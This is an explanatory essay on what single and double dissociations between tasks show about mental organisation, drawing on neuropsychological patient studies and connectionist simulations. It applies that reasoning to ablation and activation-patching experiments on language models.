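# What dissociations between cognitive tasks show about the inner organisation of language models

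## What the question asks

A dissociation occurs when a person or machine does well on one task and badly on another. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, have used dissociations as evidence of how the mind is organised since the nineteenth century. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also show dissociations. They learn to predict the next piece of a text from a very large body of writing. Developers design this learning process but don't specify what the models learn from it, so researchers have to discover any division of labour inside them. Dissociations are one kind of evidence they can use.

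A word problem might say that Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes, and ask how much she earns. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, divide such a problem into two tasks: turning the story into an expression, 12 × (50/60), and calculating its value, 10. They also test each task separately, with one prompt that asks only for the expression and another that supplies the expression and asks for its value. To isolate formulation further, they replace the numbers with letters, so that the right answer is x × (y/60) and nothing remains to calculate. Without chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer, the models they tested were better at formulating than at calculating. A model could therefore produce 12 × (50/60) correctly and then give Weng's pay as 9 dollars.

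A model that can turn a story problem into an expression but cannot work out the expression shows a single dissociation. This might happen only because calculation is harder, in which case any weak or damaged model would lose it first. A double dissociation also needs a case with the opposite pattern, here a model that can work out any expression it receives but cannot get the expression from the story. Two lesions in the same model would serve as well as two models, provided that one impairs calculation and spares formulation while the other does the reverse.

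### Three explanations

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses "mechanism" to mean the organisation of a model's internal activity, and of the operations on it, that produces some behaviour. Quite different arrangements of mechanisms could produce the failed calculation.

Formulation and calculation may belong to separate faculties. Philosophers have set demanding criteria for a mental faculty or module. Jerry Fodor's 1983 list, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, has nine features, starting with domain specificity. A simpler definition is enough for language models: a faculty is a mechanism that serves a whole domain of tasks and that damage can destroy or spare independently of other mechanisms. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture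 Emerges in Large Language Models*, defend a view of this kind for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

Formulation and calculation may instead be processing stages of one computation, with calculation using the output of formulation. The expression, or something equivalent to it, would then exist inside the model before the number does, and the error would arise late in the computation. Neither stage would have to be useful for any other task.

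Or a single mechanism may do both jobs with the same parts, and do one of them better because that job makes smaller or different demands. Research on human memory provides an example. Psychologists have commonly divided working memory, the short-term holding of material in use, into a verbal and a visuo-spatial component, partly because a distraction can disturb one kind of memory and leave the other alone. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports an experiment in which a spatial distraction harmed only the nonverbal task, while a distraction that occupied speech harmed both tasks. The experimenters then reproduced the result with a mathematical model of memory that has no separate components, by assuming that the tasks differ mainly in which features of the material people encode. With one principled change to its settings, the model also fitted a double dissociation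 from an earlier study. The pattern can therefore arise without separate components, though people may still have them.

A double dissociation does rule out some versions of the single-mechanism account. Suppose that one quantity $p$, say the fraction of a network in working order, determines both scores, so that the formulation score is $C = f(p)$ and the calculation score is $D = g(p)$, and that neither score ever falls as $p$ rises. If the left-hand of two damaged models scores lower on formulation, its $p$ must be smaller than the other model's. If it also scores higher on calculation, its $p$ must be larger, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives this proof for experiments on perception. So a difference in difficulty alone can produce a single dissociation but, apart from chance fluctuation, never a double one. The proof does not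 apply to the memory model, because more than one thing in it can vary, or to any network in which two tasks draw unevenly on different portions of a shared mechanism. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature in which distributed networks produce double dissociations without separable components.

The explanations come apart over four things that researchers can check.

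| | Separate faculties | Successive stages | One mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across tasks | The parts that calculate Weng's pay also serve other tasks in the domain, and few outside it | None required | The same parts serve formulation and calculation |
| Order | None required | Formulation precedes calculation | None required |
| Dependence | Each works without the other when a task needs only one | Calculation needs the output of formulation, and not the reverse | No separate parts, so no dependence between them |
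| Selective damage | A lesion harms one whole domain and spares the rest, whichever domain it hits | A lesion to formulation also ruins the final answer; a lesion to calculation leaves the expression intact | The harder task fails first; a double dissociation appears only if the tasks make different demands |

The one-sided damage in the column for stages appears only when the model has to solve the whole problem. If the model is given 12 × (50/60), calculation no longer depends on formulation, so a lesion to formulation should not affect its performance on that test. Two stages tested separately can therefore produce a clean double dissociation even if neither serves a whole domain. A better test of a faculty is whether its parts are reused across problems, such as whether the parts that calculate Weng's pay also work on a restaurant bill or on a date three weeks from now.

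They may well do so and still come second in Weng's problem. A faculty can carry out a stage, so both explanations can be true. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, lists four senses of the word "module", among them a part of a mental process and a mental processor or faculty, and remarks that people often confuse processes with processors. A flow chart describes processes, which happen in time, while a circuit diagram describes processors, which are parts of a machine. Han and colleagues propose both faculties and stages. They assign largely distinct neurons to their four domains, and because only the language neurons appear in the models' early layers, they suggest that language mechanisms parse the input before the reasoning mechanisms work on it. Sternberg also notes that a module may consist of smaller modules, so one mechanism at a coarse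 scale may turn out to be several stages at a finer one.

Sternberg's test applies to parts of a process. Two parts are separate modules if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter looks for one factor that affects only the first part and another that affects only the second. In the word problem, a more roundabout story should affect only formulation, and longer numbers should affect only calculation. Sternberg distinguishes this test from a double dissociation of tasks, which usually assumes a theory of which steps each task contains without testing that theory.

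### What depends on the answer

Suppose someone wants to use the model to check invoices and knows only that it got Weng's pay wrong. If the model has a poor faculty for calculation, it will get invoices wrong too, and a short test of bare sums would have predicted both failures. If the fault lies in a stage used only for word problems, the failure is very weak evidence about invoices. If a single mechanism is overloaded, the difficulty of a task matters more than its kind. The model should then manage small sums and, despite its good record at formulation, start to fail at that too once the stories become complicated enough. Scores alone do not show which prediction to rely on. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

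The same issue arises when developers try to repair a model's calculation. If calculation has its own components, further training could in principle correct them without changing formulation, but if the two abilities share components, practice at sums may also improve or worsen formulation. Developers also sometimes want to remove an ability or a body of knowledge without degrading the rest, and to do so they may need to locate the components that encode it. If the mechanism is fully shared, there are no separate components to find. Barez and colleagues warn that even a researcher who has identified and validated a mechanism may be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

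### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

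Layers add to a vector and do not replace it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and all the components of the model read from it and write to it. For layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues give

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention term has gone in. Followed back to the bottom of the stack, the equation makes the stream at any layer equal to the token's initial vector plus everything that components have written since. This is why researchers can speak of the contribution of one component, and can take it out or swap it.

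The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, blends information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the blend to the stream at the current position. In Weng's problem, heads would have to bring the 12 and the 50 to the position where the model produces the answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP layer can then combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

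When a language model computes a single token, each component can use only what earlier components have written, so a stage that needs another's output has to come later in the stack. (A written chain of thought loosens this constraint, since every token the model produces becomes input for the next.) Faculties are harder to identify than the order of stages, because individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Two mechanisms with different functions might share a neuron, and a lesion there could harm both.

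### Ablation, patching and minimal pairs

Ablating part of a model, also called lesioning it, means removing or overwriting its activity to see what fails. The crudest method sets the part's activations, the numbers it outputs, to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average activation over a set of inputs, since zero has no special meaning for the network. Ablation makes it possible to define a double dissociation exactly. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) requires that zeroing one portion of a network's activity selectively impair one task and that zeroing another portion selectively impair the other. The paper's index is positive only when each ablation harms its own task more than it harms the other one.

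Ablation removes too much at once. An activation in the middle of Weng's problem may reflect that the text is English, that it concerns wages and that the answer calls for multiplication, so zeroing it harms performance if the model needs any of these. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with the one from a run on another input, so that only the difference between the two inputs can affect the result. Researchers therefore want a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ only in what changes the answer.

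Cheng and colleagues build such pairs from stories that share the numbers 5 and 3 and differ in the verb. Say that someone has 5 apples and buys 3, or has 5 apples and eats 3. The answers are 8 and 2. Patching then takes three runs, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out. Run the "buys" story and save its activations. Run the "eats" story. Then run the "eats" story again, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the output moves from 2 towards 8. Write LD for the logit of 8 minus the logit of 2. The effect of the patch is

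$$e = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{eats}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{buys}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{eats}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the patch fully restores the "buys" result. If LD is −4 for "eats", +4 for "buys" and +2 after the patch, then $e$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

The choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. Changing the verb identifies activations relevant to the operation, while keeping the verb and changing the numbers (from 5 and 3 to 11 and 7) identifies those relevant to the operands and the calculation. Han and colleagues also have pairs for grammar, such as "the key is" and "the keys are", and for physical reasoning, where ploughed earth replaces a calm lake and the surface no longer reflects sunlight.

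It also matters which run the activation comes from. Putting an activation from the "buys" run into the "eats" run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring back 8. Putting one from the "eats" run into the "buys" run tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep 8. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If a result needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but disrupting A alone destroys it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the result back, but disrupting one has no effect.

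Real models sometimes have this redundancy. Researchers have found backup attention heads, which contribute little to a task until the head that normally performs it is disabled, and then take over. In one study, they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Half the evidence for any dissociation is that a task survives the damage, but it may survive even if the model normally uses the damaged part to perform it.

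## How neuropsychology reasons from dissociations in patients

Neuropsychologists study patients whose brains were damaged by events such as strokes and head injuries, so they cannot choose which tissue is destroyed. They usually have no test results from before the damage, and they have no undamaged copy of the patient for comparison. Researchers took more than a century to develop rules for inferring the organisation of normal minds from such cases, and they still dispute how much can be inferred this way.

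### From Broca to Teuber

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" but still understood what people said to him. A post-mortem showed damage to the left frontal lobe, and Broca concluded that this area might specialise in producing speech. Carl Wernicke later reported patients with damage further back, in the temporal lobe, who could speak but did not understand others. Together, the two kinds of patient show a double dissociation between producing language and understanding it.

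After a stroke, some people leave out grammatical words and endings and speak in fragments (agrammatic speech), while others talk fluently but put their sentences together wrongly (paragrammatic speech). *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021) reports that, among 53 people with left-hemisphere strokes, paragrammatic speech was associated with difficulty understanding syntax, but agrammatic speech was not. "Loss of grammar" may therefore cover deficits with different causes.

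The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides makes it hard to tell visual patterns apart, and Teuber wanted to know whether those lobes specialise in doing so. Showing that the same patients could still tell objects apart by touch would not be enough, because vision might be more vulnerable to damage than touch without having its own area. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) connects this caution with Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once they had lost more than about 15 per cent of the cortex, whichever part it was, but had no trouble with a simpler maze even after losing half. Performance on the two mazes dissociated although no region specialised in either. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell things apart by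 sight but not by touch, and he thought this evidence would be conclusive.

Even then, Teuber could have concluded only that the temporal lobes serve visual discrimination and not discrimination by touch. He did not have the evidence to decide whether they also serve hearing. To show that a mechanism serves one whole domain and little else, researchers have to compare many more than two tasks.

### Assumptions about minds and damage

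From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists began to study the mind rather than the brain. They still used Teuber's pair of opposite patients but no longer required the lesions to be in different places, because they wanted to identify the parts of a mental process, wherever in the brain those parts might be. To draw conclusions about the normal mind from an injured patient, they needed three assumptions, which Davies sets out using accounts by Alfonso Caramazza (1986) and Max Coltheart (2001).

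Neuropsychologists who reasoned from dissociations assumed that the mind has parts that work somewhat independently, though these parts need not have all nine of Fodor's features of modules. They also assumed that all intact minds have the same parts in the same arrangement, although a given part may work better in one person than in another. Otherwise, two patients with opposite deficits might simply have had different kinds of mind before their injuries. The same problem arises when comparing scores from two different language models, but not when comparing two lesions in the same model. Finally, they assumed that damage can weaken or remove a part or a connection but creates no new ones, and that whatever survives goes on working as before. If the brain built a new mechanism after a stroke, a spared ability might be evidence only about that mechanism.

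Caramazza concluded that averaging patients' scores can hide a dissociation, because two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different parts. If one scores 100 on reading and 50 on writing, and the other scores 50 and 100, their average is 75 on both tasks. Cognitive neuropsychologists therefore often study patients one at a time and ask whether a single theory of the normal mind can account for all of them.

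In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new material had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, fitted this view. He could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. On this view, he had lost something that only long-term memory needs.

After a severe head injury, the patient K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned pairs of words normally. This should not happen if long-term memory depends on the output of short-term memory. Tim Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, when she first described K.F. to him, that the case was theoretically impossible. They published the case together, and psychologists began to favour theories in which material can enter long-term memory without passing through short-term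 memory.

K.F. matters much more than H.M. in this argument. If the stages are successive, the later one can fail alone but the earlier one cannot, so a single patient with only the earlier stage impaired is enough to count against the proposed order. The case of another patient, G.R., similarly counted against the theory that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. He read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" sounds nothing like "guilty", but he had evidently grasped some of the meaning.

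### Losing grammar and keeping arithmetic

Arithmetic could plausibly depend on language. Children learn multiplication tables as strings of words, and swapping the numbers in 60 − 90 changes the result, much as swapping the nouns in "The lion killed the man" changes the meaning. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested this dependence in three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had large left-hemisphere lesions and severe problems with grammar. All three still understood many single words, but none could build a new clause.

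In the sentence tests, the patients had to choose which of two pictures matched a sentence such as "The man killed the lion". The wrong picture showed the lion killing the man. The arithmetic tests also required attention to order and structure.

| Test | Score expected by chance | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, out of 100 | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences, out of 100 | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
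| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical, out of 40 | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Subtractions with the larger number first or second, out of 40 | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions with the larger number first or second, out of 40 | – | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets, out of 64 | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Someone who ignores the brackets in a problem such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. S.A. made four mistakes of this kind, S.O. one and P.R. two, so most of their wrong answers had some other cause. They could also put brackets into a string of numbers in different ways and work out each result. When asked for a number between 1 and 2, and then repeatedly for a bigger one still below 2, they could keep going by adding decimal places, although P.R. was less successful at such problems than the other two.

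The results are strong evidence that an adult can calculate without the grammar needed to understand a simple sentence. They are weaker evidence for arithmetic without any grammar, since S.O. could still judge 35 of 40 sentences correctly. Varley and colleagues also report no scores from healthy people on these tests, so it is hard to say whether 45 bracket problems out of 64 is a normal score. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced competence in mathematics, but got only 11 of 20 whole-number divisions right.

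P.R.'s case shows that a score alone can mislead us about which abilities a patient has kept, because it doesn't show how he got his answers. Of the three patients, only he could produce number words in speech, but he named a quantity by counting up from one and stopping when he reached it. He couldn't name zero, which is not in the counting sequence. This is consistent with the assumption that damage only subtracts, because he was using a skill he still had in a new way.

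The results from the three men also leave open whether language and arithmetic have separate mechanisms for handling structure. Varley and colleagues suggest that each domain may have its own mechanism, or that the two may share one that the injury has disconnected from language but not from arithmetic. In either case, the men would lose grammar but keep arithmetic. They had also learned arithmetic long before they lost their grammar, so children may still need number words, or even grammar, to acquire abilities that adults can then use without them.

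### What brain imaging adds

Brain imaging had given some reason to expect the opposite result. Several studies had found that exact calculation in healthy people activates parts of the language network, a set of mainly left-hemisphere regions that includes Broca's area. Multiplication seemed to involve the angular gyrus, further back, where researchers thought people might retrieve multiplication facts in verbal form. Other studies found that calculation did not activate language areas. The regions around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, respond to quantities on both sides of the brain, often more strongly on the right.

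A brain region may be active during a task that does not need it, and lesions can help to show whether the task does need it. All three men had extensive damage to the language network and could still calculate. S.O., the only one whose angular gyrus had survived, was the worst of the three at multiplying, which counts against the idea that multiplication depends on that region. But the areas that respond to quantities lie in both hemispheres, so the undamaged right hemisphere may have done much of the calculating. These men could calculate without the damaged tissue, but that tissue may still contribute to calculation in a healthy brain.

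Coltheart has a more sweeping objection to imaging. A theory that two tasks have separate mental mechanisms does not specify where in the brain either mechanism is, so he thinks that finding activation in one place or in two neither supports nor refutes it. Davies replies that the same argument would rule out evidence from patients. The theory does not predict how a stroke will affect anyone without assumptions about how brains carry out mental processes. Without them, it is possible that every injury that destroys one mechanism also destroys the other. Coltheart accepts such assumptions when he argues from patients, so he needs a reason to refuse them for imaging. Davies seems right, although his reply doesn't make any particular imaging result persuasive.

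### One capacity, two scores

Lashley's mazes raise a problem for any single dissociation, which could arise only because one task is harder than the other. Suppose that two tasks draw on one capacity, of which a healthy person has 100 units. The easy task needs 40 units and the hard task needs 80. A person with enough units for a task scores 100 on it, and a person with fewer scores proportionally less. A patient with 90 units left scores 100 on both tasks. With 40 units left, the patient scores 100 on the easy task but only 50 on the hard one. With 20 units left, the scores are 50 and 25.

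The patient with 40 units shows a clear single dissociation even though there is only one mechanism. Shallice called this a resource artefact in his 1988 book. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate system for each.

A resource artefact is not a very natural explanation of Varley's patients. Most adults find it easier to understand "The lion killed the man" than to work out nested brackets, so if the tasks shared one capacity, arithmetic should have failed first. Still, what healthy people find hard is only a rough guide to what an injury will impair. Three men with the same pattern cannot rule out a shared capacity that grammar relies on more than arithmetic does, and ruling it out would require patients with impaired arithmetic and intact grammar.

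Opposite patterns can also mislead. Shallice showed that it isn't enough for one patient to do better on task I and another to do better on task II. Suppose that task I withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily:

| Capacity left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| 30 (patient B) | 10 | 30 |

Patient A can do better on task I than on task II, and patient B better on task II than on task I, even when the two differ only in how much of the same capacity they have lost. The sign of this is that B does worse than A on both tasks. Shallice therefore compared the patients with each other on each task, requiring A to do significantly better than B on task I and B to do significantly better than A on task II.

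No single capacity can produce this crossover if having more of it never lowers either score, because patient A would need both more and less of it than patient B. The crossover matters more than whether each patient's better score is in the normal range. Two patients may each be normal on one task and impaired on the other, but if their scores on one of the tasks are nearly the same, different amounts of damage to one system may still explain the result.

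S.A. and S.O. showed a real crossover when Varley and colleagues asked them to match number words from zero to twenty to the corresponding digits. S.A. got 71 per cent right and S.O. 100 per cent when the words were spoken, and the scores were reversed when the words were written. A single general ability to deal with number words, better preserved in one man than in the other, cannot explain this reversal.

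### What a crossover leaves open

Spoken and written words probably reach the same knowledge of number by different routes, and S.A. and S.O. each had damage to one route. Both men understood digits perfectly, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they had lost different halves of that knowledge. In general, two tasks may share most of their parts and still show a crossover, provided each uses at least one part that the other doesn't.

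Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they use all the same modules. Suppose both tasks use two modules, M1 and M2, each with 100 units of capacity in a healthy person. Task I needs 80 units of M1 and 40 of M2, while task II needs 40 of M1 and 80 of M2. The score on each task, out of 100, is set by the module that falls further short of what the task needs. If damage reduces M1 to 40 units, the score on task I falls to 50 and the score on task II stays at 100. If damage reduces M2 to 40 units instead, the scores are reversed. This is a complete double dissociation, even though both tasks use both modules. A researcher could correctly infer from it that more than one thing can go wrong, but would be wrong to infer that each task has its own module.

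Shallice also described how a double dissociation can arise without separate modules for the two abilities. One patient might have a blind patch 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but see well at 9 degrees, while another shows the reverse. The visual system has a continuous map rather than a separate faculty for each distance, and the two injuries damage different places on it.

### Reversed association

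The argument from a crossover depends on both scores rising, or at least not falling, as the capacity increases. Some quantities, such as caution in a recognition test, raise one score and lower the other. In this test, a person sees a list of words and later has to say which words in a longer list are old. A more cautious person says "old" less often, and so rejects more of the new words but also misses more of the old ones. The scores of two people who differ only in caution will therefore cross over, even though a single quantity accounts for both scores.

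Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that also excludes this possibility. They argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and that the usual interpretation of dissociations depends on an assumption few psychologists still held, that each influence is selective. They recommended looking for a reversed association, meaning any relation between two scores that rises over part of its range and falls over another.

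Suppose person A scores 80 on old words and 40 on new ones, and person B scores 40 and 80. Differences in caution alone could explain these scores. Now add person C, who scores 30 on both. Both scores rise from C to A, but from A to B one falls and the other rises. No single quantity can produce all three results if each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) define this pattern as one pair of conditions in which the two scores move together and another in which they move in opposite directions. They add that a crossover, like the one between A and B, is enough to rule out a single quantity when both tasks are known to improve with it, as one would expect of the capacity that an injury reduces.

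They also found a limit to what a reversed association shows. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that it requires processes that vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij constructed a case in which one process completely determines the other. Let $p_1$ be the strength of the first process and let the second be $p_2 = -p_1^2$. If the score on one task is the sum of the two, then

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

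which is 0.16 when $p_1$ is 0.2, rises to 0.25 when $p_1$ is 0.5, and is back at 0.16 when $p_1$ is 0.8. Now let the other task depend on the first process alone, with $t_2 = p_1$. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 raises both scores, and going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises one and lowers the other. There are two processes here, but nobody could alter one and leave the other as it was. So even this stronger test does not establish the independence that a faculty requires.

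Dunn and others later took up state-trace analysis, a related method that Donald Bamber had introduced in 1979. The researcher plots one task's score against the other's for every condition and checks whether a single rising or falling curve could pass through all the points. If it could not, either more than one underlying variable affects the scores or one of the scores does not rise or fall steadily with the variable it measures. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, defend the method against the psychologist F. Gregory Ashby but agree with him that it cannot distinguish several variables within one system from variables in several systems. They think no statistical procedure could definitively count cognitive systems, because psychologists have not adequately defined "system".

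### Sternberg's route to stages

Saul Sternberg's method does not need patients. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), he proposed using reaction times to divide a single task into stages. If each stage begins when the previous one ends, the total time is the sum of the stage times. A change that prolongs only one stage should then add the same amount of time whatever happens in the others.

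Take the task of naming the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. Suppose that it normally takes 600 milliseconds. Pale ink makes the colour harder to identify and adds 40. A conflicting word, such as "red" in green ink, makes the right name harder to retrieve and adds 100. If the two difficulties affect different stages, a conflicting word in pale ink should take 740 milliseconds. A time of 800 would suggest that they affect some stage in common, where each makes the other worse. In symbols, if $F$ is the ink and $G$ the word, Sternberg's hypothesis is

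$$T(F, G) = u(F) + v(G)$$

where $u$ is the duration of the stage that the ink affects and $v$ the duration of the stage that the word affects.

The method assumes that the total time is the sum of the times the processes take. If the two separate processes ran in parallel, the slower one would determine the total, and the effects might not add up. Conversely, two factors that influence a single process might happen to have effects that add. Because a sum is the same in either order, the times also do not show which stage comes first. Researchers have to work that out by analysing the task. For example, a person can hardly retrieve the name of a colour before identifying it.

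Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, treats the method as one case of a more general test, in which two parts are modules if each can change without the other. Reaction time is a composite measure, to which every stage contributes, so the researcher has to test a rule for how the contributions combine as well as whether the parts are separate. A pure measure reflects only one part. When people try to detect a faint signal, signal detection theory is meant to extract two pure measures from their answers: how well they can tell signal from noise, and how readily they say "yes". A fainter signal should change only the first, and a reward for saying "yes" should change only the second. Sternberg insists that each measure should stay constant across the whole range of the factor that should not affect it, since a part that seems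 unaffected at one setting may be affected at another.

### A special logic or ordinary evidence

Several critics have described cognitive neuropsychology as if it followed a rule that a double dissociation always implies separate modules, one for each task. Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut wrote in 2009 that the field's traditional logic assumed that dissociations could "unequivocally" reveal the organisation of cognition. If the field had depended on such a rule, one counterexample would have refuted it, and computer simulations have supplied several.

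Davies thinks the critics are attacking a position hardly anyone held. He has trouble naming a text that clearly states the rule, and points out that Lawrence Weiskrantz was already writing about the logical insufficiency of double dissociation in 1968. But the critics had some grounds for their reading, since Teuber had spoken of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems almost as logical inferences.

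Davies's own view, which he shares with Coltheart, is that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science. Researchers list the theories that could account for the patients and choose the one that is most probable, or that would explain the most, given everything they know. Let $T_2$ be the theory that two tasks have separate modules, $T_1$ the theory that they share one mechanism, and $D$ the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

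$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how far the observation should shift opinion. Suppose a double dissociation is ten times as probable under separate modules as under a shared mechanism. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now favour separate modules by ten to one. Someone whose other evidence favoured a shared mechanism by twenty to one should still favour it, by two to one. A double dissociation can therefore be good evidence for separate modules even when a shared mechanism remains more probable.

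This account of the method is easier to defend than a rule of deduction, but it makes the conclusion depend on which rival theories people have thought of. When cognitive neuropsychologists explained the mind with diagrams of boxes and arrows, a diagram with a separate box for each task was often the only serious candidate, so a double dissociation looked decisive. Simulated networks have added rivals that can produce the same pattern, and researchers can now try to estimate $P(D \mid T_1)$.

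Teuber's original requirement, that the two patients have damage in different places, then becomes useful again. If random damage anywhere in a single network can occasionally spare one task or the other, there is no particular reason to expect patients who lose arithmetic to have lesions in a different region from those who lose grammar. Separate modules in separate regions would produce that difference. Davies agrees with Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who simulated random damage, that lesions which do not overlap strengthen the case for separate mechanisms. Cognitive neuropsychologists had dropped the location of the damage from their definition because they were studying the mind, but location can help decide between two theories of the mind that predict the same scores.

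## Double dissociations from single networks and a microprocessor

Since the 1970s, researchers have used artificial neural networks and computer chips to find out when a double dissociation misleads. After damaging such a system, they can at least partly check their inferences against how it is built, because its designers know which units connect to which, or what each circuit does. A neuropsychologist who infers separate mechanisms from two patients cannot check the inference this way.

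### Concrete and abstract words

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), cites two patients with opposite reading problems. P.W. could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while C.A.V. could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. These results don't prove that the brain has a separate mechanism for each kind of word. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examines a network, first published by Plaut and Tim Shallice in 1993, that shows the same pattern after damage but has no such mechanisms.

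The network learns to read 40 short words aloud. Half are concrete and half abstract, and they come in pairs that look alike, such as "tart" and "tact". The network works in steps:

1. Thirty-two units represent the letters of the word.
2. The letter units send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units that represent features of meaning. This direct pathway produces a rough version of the word's meaning.
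3. The meaning units send signals to 10 "clean-up" units, which send signals back. After several cycles, this loop pulls a nearly correct pattern towards the meaning of a word the network knows.
4. Further units turn the meaning into a pronunciation.

Plaut and Shallice chose the features of meaning by hand and gave concrete words more of them. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units strongly. An abstract word activates few, so the clean-up units stay closer to halfway between on and off. Abstract words therefore get less help from the clean-up loop and depend more on the direct pathway.

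To imitate brain damage, Plaut and Shallice removed a random fraction of the connections at one site and tested the network's reading. They did this 50 times for each site and each amount of damage. The undamaged network read every word correctly. These are the average scores after two of the lesions:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
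| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

On average, these lesions produce the crossover that Shallice required. The network does better on concrete words and worse on abstract ones after damage to the direct pathway than after damage to the clean-up loop. A damaged direct pathway produces a poorer first version of a word's meaning, but the loop can still correct it for many concrete words. When most of the loop is gone, the network can still get many abstract words right through the direct pathway alone, but it fails on most concrete words.

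Neither site is a module for either kind of word. Every word must go through the direct pathway, and with 70 per cent of the connections from the letters removed, the network reads only 7.4 per cent of concrete words and 1.5 per cent of abstract ones. A mild lesion to the clean-up loop, removing a fifth of the connections into the clean-up units, leaves the two scores almost equal, at 78.9 and 78.8 per cent.

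One site produces a rough meaning and the other corrects it, so it would be a mistake to name them after concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is mostly about whether to call the two sites "modules", and suggests that modellers stop using the word. But the choice of word matters if people take "module" to mean something that serves a whole domain, because neither site does.

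The simulation is more convincing as a counterexample than as an explanation of how P.W. and C.A.V. read, because it can explain this only if concrete words have richer meanings for people, as they do in the network.

### Random damage

The scores in the table are averages, and lesions of the same size at the same site can have different effects. Plaut argued that this variation makes single patients hard to interpret. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, add that random damage to either of his pathways could produce either deficit. They trained a simpler network to map a word's sounds directly to its meaning, with clean-up connections among the meaning units. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning produced opposite deficits in different copies of the network, whatever the amount of damage. Damage to the connections among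 the meaning units impaired only concrete words. Their conference abstract does not give the frequency of each deficit, so the results show only that both can occur.

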